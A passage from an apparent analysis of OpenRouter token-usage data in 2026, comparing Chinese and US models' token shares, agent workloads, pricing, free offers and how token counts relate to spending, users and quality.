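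M2.5 supplied most of the next jump in the Chinese total. Press coverage in February reported that the platform gained 3.21 trillion tokens in the week of February 9–15, and that M2.5 added 1.44 trillion of them, or 45%. Working backwards from the February 22 leaderboard gives a similar figure for M2.5, about 1.36 trillion, and about 0.5 trillion for GLM-5. Together the two new models had slightly more tokens than the 1.85 trillion increase in the Chinese total, so the older Chinese models contributed nothing to the increase.

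The 3.21 trillion gain helps to date the platform totals discussed earlier. Adding it to humanspiral's round figure of 10 trillion for February 2–8 gives 13.2 trillion for the next week, which is closer to 13.95 trillion than to 12.1 trillion. The larger unlisted remainder is therefore the better assumption for February 9–15. With a remainder that size, a 17-point US lead over Chinese models among the unlisted tokens would have been enough to reverse the overall Chinese lead.

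The evidence for a Chinese lead is stronger for the following week. *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm a16z, put MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot at about 45% of OpenRouter's tokens. Four of the top five models that week were open-weight, which matches the late-February leaderboards. Adding DeepSeek would bring the Chinese share to about half.

The Chinese total rose from 4.12 trillion tokens to 5.16 trillion in the second week, mostly because that week included seven days of M2.5 use instead of four. M2.5 processed 1.44 trillion tokens in its first four days, an average of 0.36 trillion a day, and about 2.45 trillion in February 16–22, or 0.35 trillion a day. Its increase of about a trillion tokens accounts for almost all of the rise in the Chinese total.

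### Why agents use so many tokens

Because an agent resends the earlier text at every step, its token use grows faster than the number of steps. If the first call contains S tokens of input and each call adds d tokens to the conversation, the combined input of n calls is

nS + d × n(n − 1)/2.

In the earlier example, S was 10,000, d was 2,000 and 20 calls used 580,000 input tokens. If the job takes 40 calls, the first term is 400,000 and the second is 1,560,000, for a total of 1.96 million, which is 3.4 times as many tokens for twice as many calls.

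The starting text is often long too. Before an agent does any work, it sends text that includes definitions of every tool it may call and descriptions of its skills, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*, an account of a talk by OpenRouter's Chris Clark.

To separate agents from people, OpenRouter gives each API key (the code that identifies a customer's program) a score from 0 to 1. The score combines seven weighted signals, including how often the key's requests use tools, the time between requests and how many tools the customer makes available. Keys that score 0.5 or more count as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as "mixed".

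| October 2026 averages | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that used a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median gap between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |

The two groups behave very differently, which suggests that the classifier is detecting a real difference. But OpenRouter hasn't published the weights, so nobody outside the company can repeat the classification or see how much the result depends on the cutoffs. The labels also describe the key's behavior rather than who is using it, so a programmer who watches an agent closely and approves each step may still have an agentic key.

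By this method, agents' tokens passed humans' tokens in the week of February 2, and February 6 was the first day they did. Because some keys are mixed, agents could pass humans without having half of all tokens. Agents' share of all tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% by November 2026.

Agents therefore overtook people a week before Chinese models overtook US ones. That order is consistent with agents having put Chinese models in the lead, but it doesn't show which models the agents were using. OpenRouter also launched Pony Alpha, the free stealth version of GLM-5, on February 6. According to *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face, a site where companies publish open-weight models, Pony Alpha processed over 40 billion tokens that day. That was about 3% of daily traffic at the time, so it could have changed which side led only if the two were already close.

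### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a more direct link between agents and Chinese models. Willison (2026) noted on February 15 that the project, whose first code dated from November 25, 2025, already had 196,000 stars, which are developers' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub.

a16z reported that OpenClaw's share of OpenRouter's tokens surged to about 13% in two weeks, mostly through open-weight models. A post by GPTProto Official, an AI vendor, read the weekly values off a16z's chart as 6.7% for the week of February 2 and 13% for the week of February 9. If those shares are right, OpenClaw went from about 0.7 trillion tokens to 1.8 trillion and supplied about a third of the platform's growth that week. Some of those tokens are the same ones that M2.5 added.

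The vendor's post needs careful reading because it also put OpenClaw's volume at about 180 billion tokens, which is only about 1.3% of a 13.95 trillion-token week. The 13% figure is safer because a16z published it too.

Some open-weight models are American. In a customer story about Arcee AI, NVIDIA described Arcee's Trinity as a top open model on OpenClaw, so part of OpenClaw's traffic belongs in the US total. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of that traffic by country for February.

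OpenClaw also made Chinese models easy to choose. *OpenClaw Rolls Out Support For Models Competing With Google Deepmind, OpenAI*, from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, covered its addition of Kimi K2.5 at the start of the month. It quoted a February 1 post that described Kimi K2.5 as free "out of the box" and MiniMax's models as available through a single login. Tech Wire Asia's *Lower prices are changing how AI agents are built and run* (2026) linked the change to concern about the cost of tokens. Users who logged in to MiniMax this way probably reached its servers directly, in which case their tokens never appeared in OpenRouter's data.

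### What one agent task cost

In February, M2.5's input price was about a seventeenth of Claude Opus 4.6's. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $3.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 |

Standard M2.5 cost $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, according to a price list that LLM Stats (2026) published on February 21. Kilo, which makes a coding agent called Kilo Code, also gave the input price as $0.30 at launch. In its launch announcement, MiniMax listed a faster version, M2.5-Lightning, at $0.30 for input and $2.40 for output, and wrote that standard M2.5 "costs half that". That would make the input price $0.15, but only the output price was half.

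GLM-5 cost more than some coverage suggested. Chinese reports gave its input price as $0.30, the same as M2.5's. Hugging Face listed Z.ai's official prices as $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output, while Price Per Token's *GLM 5 API Pricing 2026* (2026) listed prices from $0.95 and $2.55 on February 27. OpenRouter's *Z.ai*, a later copy of the model's listing, shows hosts charging each pair of prices, so Hugging Face and Price Per Token probably recorded different hosts.

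MiniMax reported that M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which a model fixes real bugs in software projects. Suppose 99% of those tokens are input, as they were for agents on OpenRouter in October. The bill is then:

| Cost of 3.52 million tokens | No caching | 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | $1.09 | $0.25 |
| GLM-5 | $3.60 | $1.09 |
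| Claude Opus 4.6 | $18.30 | $4.19 |

With caching, the host saves its work on text it has already processed and charges less when the agent sends that text again. The last column uses Kilo's average input price for M2.5 with caching ($0.06), the listed cached price for GLM-5 ($0.20) and Anthropic's usual cached rate, a tenth of the normal input price. It excludes any charge for initially storing the text. Caching cuts every bill by at least 70%, but Opus still costs about 17 times as much as M2.5 for the same number of tokens.

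The two models may not need the same number of tokens per task, though. MiniMax put M2.5's cost per task at 10% of Opus 4.6's, while the table gives 6%. The two figures agree if Opus used about 2.1 million tokens on the average task. M2.5 would then have used 1.7 times as many tokens for the same work, a larger ratio than the Chinese lead of 1.4 to 1 in the week of February 9–15. This is an indirect calculation from one company's benchmark, so it can't be used to correct the national totals. But it shows that a model can rise in a token ranking partly because it uses more tokens per task.

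Low prices are a plausible reason for the rise, but customers didn't visibly leave the leading US models, whose combined tokens held steady through mid-February. M2.5's traffic more likely came from new agent jobs, less popular models and other Chinese models. Kimi K2.5's token count fell 20% in M2.5's first full week.

OpenRouter's price data show that agents moved to cheaper tokens during the year. In the week of January 5, tokens used through agentic keys cost an average of $1.00 per million, compared with $0.82 for human keys. By the week of November 9, the averages were $0.12 for agentic keys and $0.41 for human keys. These two dates are ten months apart, so they can't show how much of the change happened in February.

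One proposed reason for the low prices is that these are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component that picks a few of them for each token. Computation depends mainly on the active parameters, though the host must keep all the parameters in memory. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters out of 744 billion, according to Hugging Face, while M2.5 has 9.8 billion active parameters.

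Prices roughly track active parameters for GLM-5, which has four times as many as M2.5 and costs about three times as much. But StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash has 11 billion active parameters, slightly more than M2.5, and its paid version costs a third as much for input. Prices also depend on competition between hosts and a company's willingness to lose money. The design can't explain the gap with Claude either, because Anthropic doesn't publish how Opus is built, and Opus may well be a mixture-of-experts model itself.

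### Free offers in February and March

At least seven models were free somewhere during these weeks. For those free on OpenRouter itself, some token counts are available.

| Model | Free offer | Known volume |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Kilo Code, for a week at launch | None published |
| Trinity Large Preview | OpenRouter, from January 27 | 0.44 trillion in February 15–21 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | OpenRouter, from January 29 | About 0.8 trillion in March 2–8, 1.34 trillion the next week |
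| Pony Alpha | OpenRouter, from February 6 | Over 40 billion on its first day |
| GLM-5 | Kilo Code, "for a limited time" from launch | None published |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Kilo Code, for its first week | None published |
| Hunter Alpha | OpenRouter, from March 11 | 0.67 trillion in March 9–15 |

The US had a large free model too. OpenRouter (2026) lists Trinity as free from its release, and NVIDIA put the model's total at 3.37 trillion tokens in two months, an average of about 0.4 trillion a week.

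The totals for February 9–15 may leave out Pony Alpha, which GLM-5 replaced on February 11. At 40 billion tokens a day, three days of Pony Alpha would add about 0.12 trillion to the Chinese total. That is too little to make the lead safe, unless the model's use grew very quickly after its first day.

The three Kilo offers are harder to assess because they affected OpenRouter's rankings only if Kilo sent the requests through OpenRouter. Kilo's *We're Making Kimi K2.5 Free For One Week* told users to select "Moonshot: Kimi K2.5 (free)", and this OpenRouter-style label suggests that it did. The tokens may not have appeared under a free version in the rankings, since Kilo or the model's author could have paid the normal price for them. The volume could have been large, as Kilo's *The Secret is Out*, which announced the GLM-5 offer, said Kilo had more than 1.5 million users.

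### The late-February fall

The models that fell in late February were the recent launches. The table compares the February 22 leaderboard with CGTN's February 28 figures, in trillions of tokens.

| Model | Released | February 15–21 | February 21–27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 12 | 2.83 | 1.7 | −40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27 | 1.10 | 0.6 | −45% |
| GLM-5 | February 11 | 0.95 | 0.6 | −37% |
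| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2025 | 0.74 | 0.8 | +8% |

CGTN gave "more than" 0.6 trillion for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, so their falls may be slightly smaller than these figures show. DeepSeek V3.2, the oldest of the four, gained a little, although a cause that hurt Chinese models in general should have hurt it too.

Gemini 3 Flash could have taken only a small part of the traffic lost by M2.5, the model with the largest fall, unless it surged briefly in the one week without published counts. One of the two explanations in press coverage was that Gemini 3 Flash had drawn users away because it was cheaper. At Google's list prices of $0.50 for input and $3.00 for output, it was cheaper than GLM-5 but more expensive than M2.5. Between the leaderboards for February 15–21 and February 18–24, M2.5 lost 0.74 trillion tokens and Gemini 3 Flash gained 0.07 trillion. A month later Gemini 3 Flash stood at 0.95 trillion,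 barely above its late-February level.

The other explanation for M2.5's drop was an update to OpenClaw, which was large enough to make this possible. It accounted for 13% of the platform's tokens, or about 1.8 trillion a week, while M2.5 fell by about 0.9 trillion between February 16–22 and the following week. To cause the whole drop, an update would have had to move half of OpenClaw's traffic off M2.5 in a few days. OpenClaw's developers made 10,000 recorded changes in under three months, so a drop in almost any week would coincide with an update, whether or not the update caused it. Testing this explanation would require a count of OpenClaw's tokens by model before and after a particular release.

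M2.5's use fell by about half between February 17 and February 22, so an OpenClaw update from the last week of the month would have come too late to cause the fall. M2.5 processed 1.44 trillion tokens in its first four days. The leaderboard implies 0.95 trillion for the first three, which leaves 0.49 trillion for Sunday, February 15. Comparing the two late-February leaderboards shows that M2.5 averaged 0.25 trillion fewer tokens a day in February 22–24 than in February 15–17, a drop of about half the February 15 figure.

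Kilo's free week for M2.5 ended around February 19, in the middle of that fall. This fits the timing of the fall better than either reported explanation, but it doesn't prove that the end of the offer caused it. OpenRouter's model pages list the public apps that send the most traffic to each model, so a copy of M2.5's page saved in mid-February could show whether Kilo's share was big enough to explain the fall. The end of this offer can't account for Kimi K2.5's decline, because Kimi's own free week had ended early in the month.

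Developers testing new models at launch is a simpler explanation that covers all three models. The venture investor Tunguz found that OpenRouter's token volumes jump when open models launch, as developers test them on a large scale, and then settle at a new level. M2.5 followed much the same pattern. It averaged 0.22 trillion tokens a day in the week of February 23–March 1, then 0.27 and 0.25 trillion in the next two weeks, about half its peak. The free week and OpenClaw may also have contributed, since both affect how many people test a new model and for how long.

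### The March recovery

Step 3.5 Flash supplied most of the recovery in the week of March 2–8, but its price doesn't explain the timing. OpenRouter's *StepFun* (2026), the listing for the free version, dates it to January 29 and shows a price of $0, so it had already been free for more than a month.

Step 3.5 Flash's use with OpenClaw changed in early March. GMT8 Press' *Step 3.5 Flash jumped to the top of the OpenClaw rankings* (2026) reported on March 6 that the model had been OpenClaw's most used for two days. A post on Product Hunt, a site where people recommend new software, gave the same ranking for OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter and pointed readers to the free quota there. These reports are better evidence than a matching date because they identify an app that sent the tokens.

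GMT8 Press credited the rise to StepFun's decision on March 4 to publish Step 3.5 Flash's earlier training checkpoints and training software. The release would mostly interest people who train models, and it changed nothing for people using the model through OpenRouter. But it may have worked as publicity. A free model is especially attractive for an agent that runs all day, so a little attention among OpenClaw's users could have produced a lot of tokens.

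The model's traffic kept growing, reaching 1.34 trillion tokens in the week of March 9–15. OpenRouter lists the paid version at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. At those prices, with 99% of tokens as input, the week's traffic would have cost about $137,000 before any caching discount. Some users would presumably have run fewer jobs if they had been paying.

Without Step 3.5 Flash, China would have trailed the US in the week of March 2–8, with about 3.4 trillion tokens against 3.63 trillion, and barely led in the week of March 9–15, with 3.35 trillion against 3.29 trillion. These totals don't count the model that would have taken its place on the list each week. Adding Hunter Alpha to the second week restores a clear Chinese lead, but Hunter Alpha was also free. If nearly all of Step 3.5 Flash's traffic went through its free version, the two models' free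 tokens made up 37% of that week's corrected Chinese total of 5.36 trillion.

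## What a lead in tokens says about spending, users and the wider market

Token totals don't show how much customers paid, how many customers there were or how good the answers were. In the notes to its rankings, which count tokens or requests, OpenRouter says, "None of them measures users or spend." There is other evidence on each of these questions, though little of it dates from February.

### Spending

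Spending is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, so a cheap model can have most of the tokens and little of the money. In the week of February 16–22, MiniMax M2.5 had about 2.45 trillion tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 about 0.63 trillion. Nearly all of an agent's tokens are input, so the two input prices, $0.30 and $5.00 per million, are enough for a rough bill:

| | Tokens | Share of tokens | Bill | Share of bill |
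|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.45 trillion | 80% | $0.74 million | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.63 trillion | 20% | $3.15 million | 81% |

M2.5 processed four times as many tokens as Opus, but would have had to process almost 17 times as many to match Opus's bill. Caching would lower both bills, and any free M2.5 tokens would lower that model's bill further.

The same arithmetic works for whole countries. The brokerage CLSA estimated Chinese and US models' shares of OpenRouter's tokens and dollars, and 东方财富网's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026) carried the results in October:

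| | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, January | 22% | 65% |
| Share of dollars, January | 6% | 94% |
| Share of tokens, September | 65% | 31% |
| Share of dollars, September | 30% | 70% |

Dividing a country's share of dollars by its share of tokens gives its relative price. In September this was 0.46 for Chinese models and 2.26 for US ones, so a token from a US model cost 4.9 times as much. This agrees with CLSA's own estimate that Chinese models were about 80% cheaper. In January the ratio was 5.3.

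At those prices, Chinese models needed about five times as many tokens as US models to lead in spending. By NBD's totals, they had 1.4 times as many in the first week of February and 1.9 times as many in the second. So US models would have received more than 70% of spending on listed models in both weeks. Counting unlisted models would probably widen the US lead in dollars, because NBD's totals left out OpenAI's models, among others.

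This test gives the wrong answer for NBD's later totals because by then the list covered only a small part of US usage. In the week of November 2–8, listed Chinese models had 8.3 times as many tokens as listed US ones, which by this test would put them ahead in dollars too. But OpenRouter reports in its 2026 study that closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of all spending on the platform, even though open-weight models had 73% of the tokens in the week of November 9. CLSA similarly put open-weight models at 29% of revenue in late September.

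Not all open-weight models are Chinese, though. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model, had 18.5 trillion tokens in thirty days on a November leaderboard. This was the free version, so those tokens added nothing to anyone's share of spending.

In April, much of the dollar gap came from Anthropic, which Codesota estimated had 12.3% of tokens and 45.8% of dollars over four weeks. By Codesota's figures, the six Chinese companies together had 52% of tokens and 22% of dollars.

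Codesota had no spending records, so it multiplied each company's tokens by an average price from OpenRouter's catalog. This implies total spending of about $160 million over the four weeks, or $40 million a week, which is almost certainly too high. CLSA put the platform's revenue at just over $1.5 billion a year, or about $29 million a week, in late September, when OpenRouter was handling more than seven times as many tokens. The catalog prices probably leave out caching discounts, and Codesota may also have applied a price to free tokens. Its spending shares are more reliable than its dollar amounts, provided the error is about the same for every company.

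Token growth also overstates growth in spending. OpenRouter reports that paid tokens grew 52-fold from early January to late November, while spending on them grew 8.4-fold, because the average price per token fell 84%. Since early October, weekly spending hasn't kept up with token use.

The token lead may still matter commercially. CLSA found that weekly spending on Chinese models rose 27-fold between January and September, while their tokens rose 67-fold. It called this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper or more efficient to use increases total consumption. The numbers fit that description, but they don't isolate the effect of price. OpenRouter also credits the shift to better open-weight models, which became capable of agents' work during the same months.

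Yicai Global was less positive in November, describing "monetization challenges despite the traffic lead". The two views are compatible, because Chinese models' share of spending had grown fivefold since January, to 30% in September, but was still less than half the US share. In the last full week of September, Anthropic had 28% of spending, OpenAI 27%, and Z.ai, the leading Chinese company, 10.5%.

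### Users and where they are

Chinese models' lead looks much smaller in requests than in tokens. On OpenRouter's request chart for the week beginning November 2, DeepSeek had 31.8%, Z.ai 7.4%, Alibaba's Qwen 5.7% and Tencent 2.3%, a total of 47.2%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 38.7%. That is a lead of 1.2 to 1, compared with 8.3 to 1 in NBD's token totals for the same week. These figures assume that the third-placed company, whose name is blank in the chart's text version, is Google, the only company of that size otherwise missing.

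Some of the difference arises because the request chart combines all of a company's models, while NBD counted only the listed ones. The rest comes from the size of requests. In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests.

The number of requests doesn't show the number of users either, because a single company's agent can make thousands of requests an hour. OpenRouter's rankings don't give how many customers each model has, so one country's models could lead in tokens with far fewer customers than the other's.

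One claim is that 47% of OpenRouter's users were in the US and 6% in China. Its original source is unclear, but it is probably based on the December 2025 study by Aubakirova and Midha. They reported that more than half of OpenRouter's usage came from outside the US, which leaves slightly under half inside it. They also found that 4.95% of tokens were in simplified Chinese, so 6% for China is plausible. If the claim does come from that study, the percentages measure each country's share of usage, not its share of users.

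Aubakirova and Midha took each customer's location from the billing address because location data from the requests was usually imprecise or anonymized. They acknowledge that some customers pay through a third party or a shared company account, and that a large company may bill all its offices to one country. A developer in Shenzhen whose employer pays from Singapore would count as being in Singapore.

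The study's regional figures measure spending. North America accounted for less than half of it in most weeks, and Asia's share rose from about 13% to about 31% by late 2025. Asia includes Japan, India and Singapore, so its share can't be used as a figure for China. Customers who prefer cheap models also have a larger share of tokens than of spending.

Even so, the 6% helps test whether people in China produced the February lead. Suppose they accounted for 6% of a week's 13.95 trillion tokens, or 0.84 trillion, and used only listed Chinese models. Removing those tokens would leave Chinese models with 3.28 trillion in February 9–15 and 4.32 trillion in February 16–22. Both totals still exceed those of listed US models (2.94 and 2.7 trillion). If people in China had twice that share, Chinese models would still lead in the second week but not in the first.

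### US companies' use of Chinese models

The most direct evidence about US customers is the CNBC series that started above 30% in the week of February 8 and peaked at 46%. In a passage reprinted by the website HumanProgress, CNBC described the figures as "the share of tokens used by U.S. companies on Chinese AI models" through OpenRouter. This is narrower than Park's description of them as shares of enterprise tokens. Quartz (2026) also took them to be shares of US companies' own token use. The share averaged 11% over the previous 12 months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

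February 8 was the day before NBD's first week of Chinese leadership began, so US companies took part in the February surge. They don't seem to have been using more Chinese tokens than American ones yet. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a Wallstreetcn chart note, dates that shift to March and gives a later Chinese share of about 58%, three times the mid-January level.

The two accounts differ on the peak. CNBC put it at 46% in a report published on July 7, while 华尔街见闻 put the share at 63% in the first week of July. CNBC's data may have ended in June, but then the share would have had to rise by at least 17 percentage points almost immediately. 华尔街见闻 also called 58% a record despite the earlier 63%, so one of its numbers may be an average over several weeks. The accounts are more consistent about the start of the year. 华尔街见闻's figures imply a share of about 19% in mid-January, a third of 58%, which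 is consistent with CNBC's series passing 30% in early February.

Companies have described the same change themselves. *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* (许), a fuller account of the CNBC report, describes how the AI startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June. Lindy's chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was switching to Chinese models to cut costs.

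The CNBC figure covers only the tokens US companies sent through OpenRouter, so none of this shows Chinese models' share of the US market. Suppose a company sends 95 billion tokens a month directly to Anthropic and 5 billion through OpenRouter, of which 2 billion go to Chinese models. Chinese models would then account for 40% of the company's tokens in CNBC's data but only 2% of its total tokens. Companies may well split their work this way, buying their main model directly and using a router to try others or run cheap jobs.

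Spending records from outside OpenRouter suggest that most US businesses still buy elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported in late August that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated in data from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI. Among Ramp's customers that paid for AI, 6.1% paid for a model-serving platform in July, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms are one of the main ways to get Chinese models, but they also sell others, and a company running an open-weight model on its own servers wouldn't pay for one. The 6.1% is also a share of businesses, so a company that spends $50 a month counts as much as one that spends $500,000.

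A company's name on a list of adopters doesn't show how much it uses Chinese models. Airbnb appeared in reports of such companies, but it told CNBC that its AI work ran mainly on US models and that its use of Chinese ones was "limited" (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*). According to 许, GLM-5.2 made the top five by June or July on LaunchLemonade, a platform for building agents in regulated industries, but Claude and ChatGPT were still the most used.

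### OpenRouter's size next to the wider market

As Yicai Global noted, OpenRouter's data exclude model companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, models on companies' own servers, and consumer apps and websites. If the platform's total for a mid-February week was 13.95 trillion tokens, OpenRouter was handling about 2 trillion a day. Aubakirova and Midha published a comparable figure for OpenAI, and Yang collected the others in the table.

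| What the figure covers | Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, all models | Mid-February 2026 | 2 trillion |
| OpenAI's API | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion |
| Google's Gemini models, through APIs | Last quarter of 2025 | About 14 trillion |
| All token use in China, official figure | March 2026 | Over 140 trillion |
| ByteDance's Doubao model | April 2026 | Over 120 trillion |

OpenRouter's February traffic was 23% of what OpenAI's API had handled four months earlier. The true ratio was probably lower, since OpenAI's traffic is likely to have grown in the meantime. A fairer comparison uses the last week of November 2025, when OpenRouter handled more than 1 trillion tokens a day, about 12% of OpenAI's October average. (That daily figure also fits Yicai Global's weekly total for late 2025 better than the lower one in OpenRouter's annual report.)

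OpenRouter's data isn't enough to determine which country's models developers used more overall. Chinese models led on OpenRouter by 2.46 trillion tokens in the week of February 16–22, or 0.35 trillion a day. That daily lead equals 4% of the daily traffic on OpenAI's API alone, so US models could easily have been ahead once direct use was counted. Chinese companies have direct customers too, but the table has no API figures for DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot.

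OpenRouter's mix of models also differs from the market's. In Codesota's April count, OpenAI's models handled about 0.27 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, roughly 3% of what OpenAI's own API had handled in October. A developer who wants only OpenAI's models has little reason to go through another company. One who wants only DeepSeek's has more reason to use OpenRouter, because it makes switching between an open-weight model's hosts easy. Its figures may therefore lean toward open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese.

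China's official figure is much larger than any of these. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, announced in March that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day. In the week before the announcement, OpenRouter handled about 2.9 trillion a day, or 2% of that.

The official figure counts all tokens used in China, including those from foreign models, while NBD grouped tokens by the model author's country, regardless of where the customer was. The official figure also has to include far more than developers' API calls. Yang pointed out that the Chinese cloud platforms and OpenRouter together fell well short of 140 trillion tokens, and that ByteDance's disclosure about Doubao in April explained most of the gap. Yang attributed much of Doubao's volume to AI-generated video. A single video can use tens of millions of tokens, as many as M2.5 used on several software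 repairs in MiniMax's benchmark.

It would be just as misleading to divide 140 trillion by OpenAI's 8.6 trillion and conclude that China uses 16 times as much AI as OpenAI's customers do. The 140 trillion figure covers a whole country, including its consumer apps, while OpenAI's figure is from five months earlier and covers only its API, not ChatGPT.

### Usage and quality

A model's token count depends on its price, its tokenizer, how much text each job requires and how many customers know about it, as well as its quality. According to OpenRouter's notes, a higher total shows how much people use a model, not which model is best for a task.

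Poor performance can raise a model's token count. Suppose two models use the same number of tokens per attempt, and an agent retries each job until it succeeds. A model that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average (1 / 0.8), while one that succeeds half the time needs 2. If customers gave both models the same number of jobs, the weaker one would process 60% more tokens.

Price visibly affects token totals even among one company's models. On the November leaderboard, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash had 57 trillion tokens over thirty days and GLM 5.3 had 19.2 trillion. "Flash" usually means a faster, cheaper version, and few people would take the Flash model's higher total as evidence that it was the better model.

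Models ranked differently by ability than by tokens. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis that combines scores from several tests. On September 1, closed models held the top four places on that index and open-weight models the next four. That month, Yicai Global wrote that Chinese models led in tokens "despite lacking in intelligent capabilities".

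The gap in ability was small, however. Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price. According to 许, GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of agents, at about a fifth of the cost. High volume doesn't prove that a model is the best or that its customers are settling for a bad one.

The best argument for taking the token counts seriously is that OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models. Tunguz made this case while acknowledging that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy". Its developers can compare price and performance daily and send each request to whichever model suits it, sometimes by changing only a name in the code. A company with a year's contract and software built around one supplier may stay with a model it no longer prefers. Fortune made a similar point about US companies in August,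 writing that nobody was forcing Chinese AI on them and that they were choosing it one workload at a time.

Two findings support this view. Aubakirova and Midha found that open-weight models in 2025 kept their gains after their launch weeks, and took this as a sign of real production use. M2.5 lost about half its daily traffic after its February 2026 peak, but it was still the most-used model on the platform in early March.

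The other comes from Vercel, a web hosting company whose AI Gateway competes with OpenRouter. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported that open-weight models handled 56% of AI Gateway's tokens in August. So the move toward open-weight models wasn't limited to OpenRouter, although both services attract developers who want a choice of models.

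Vercel also reported how many customers adopted a model, which OpenRouter's rankings don't show. 许 wrote that in GLM-5.2's first full week on AI Gateway, its daily tokens grew about 27-fold and the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. The average customer was using about a third as many tokens as before. That looks like many developers making small trials, and one or two heavy users can't have caused the whole rise.

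But a model's token count doesn't show how many people chose it. A developer who sets an agent's model once may generate billions of tokens without considering the choice again, and people who use that developer's app may not know which model it uses. Free offers also affected several of the February and March totals, and a developer's use of a free model doesn't show that they would pay for it.

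Developers who choose freely weigh both price and quality, and token counts can't show how much each mattered. Many OpenRouter customers evidently found Chinese models good enough for some of their work at the price. Finding out which model would do the work best requires testing each one on the same jobs.
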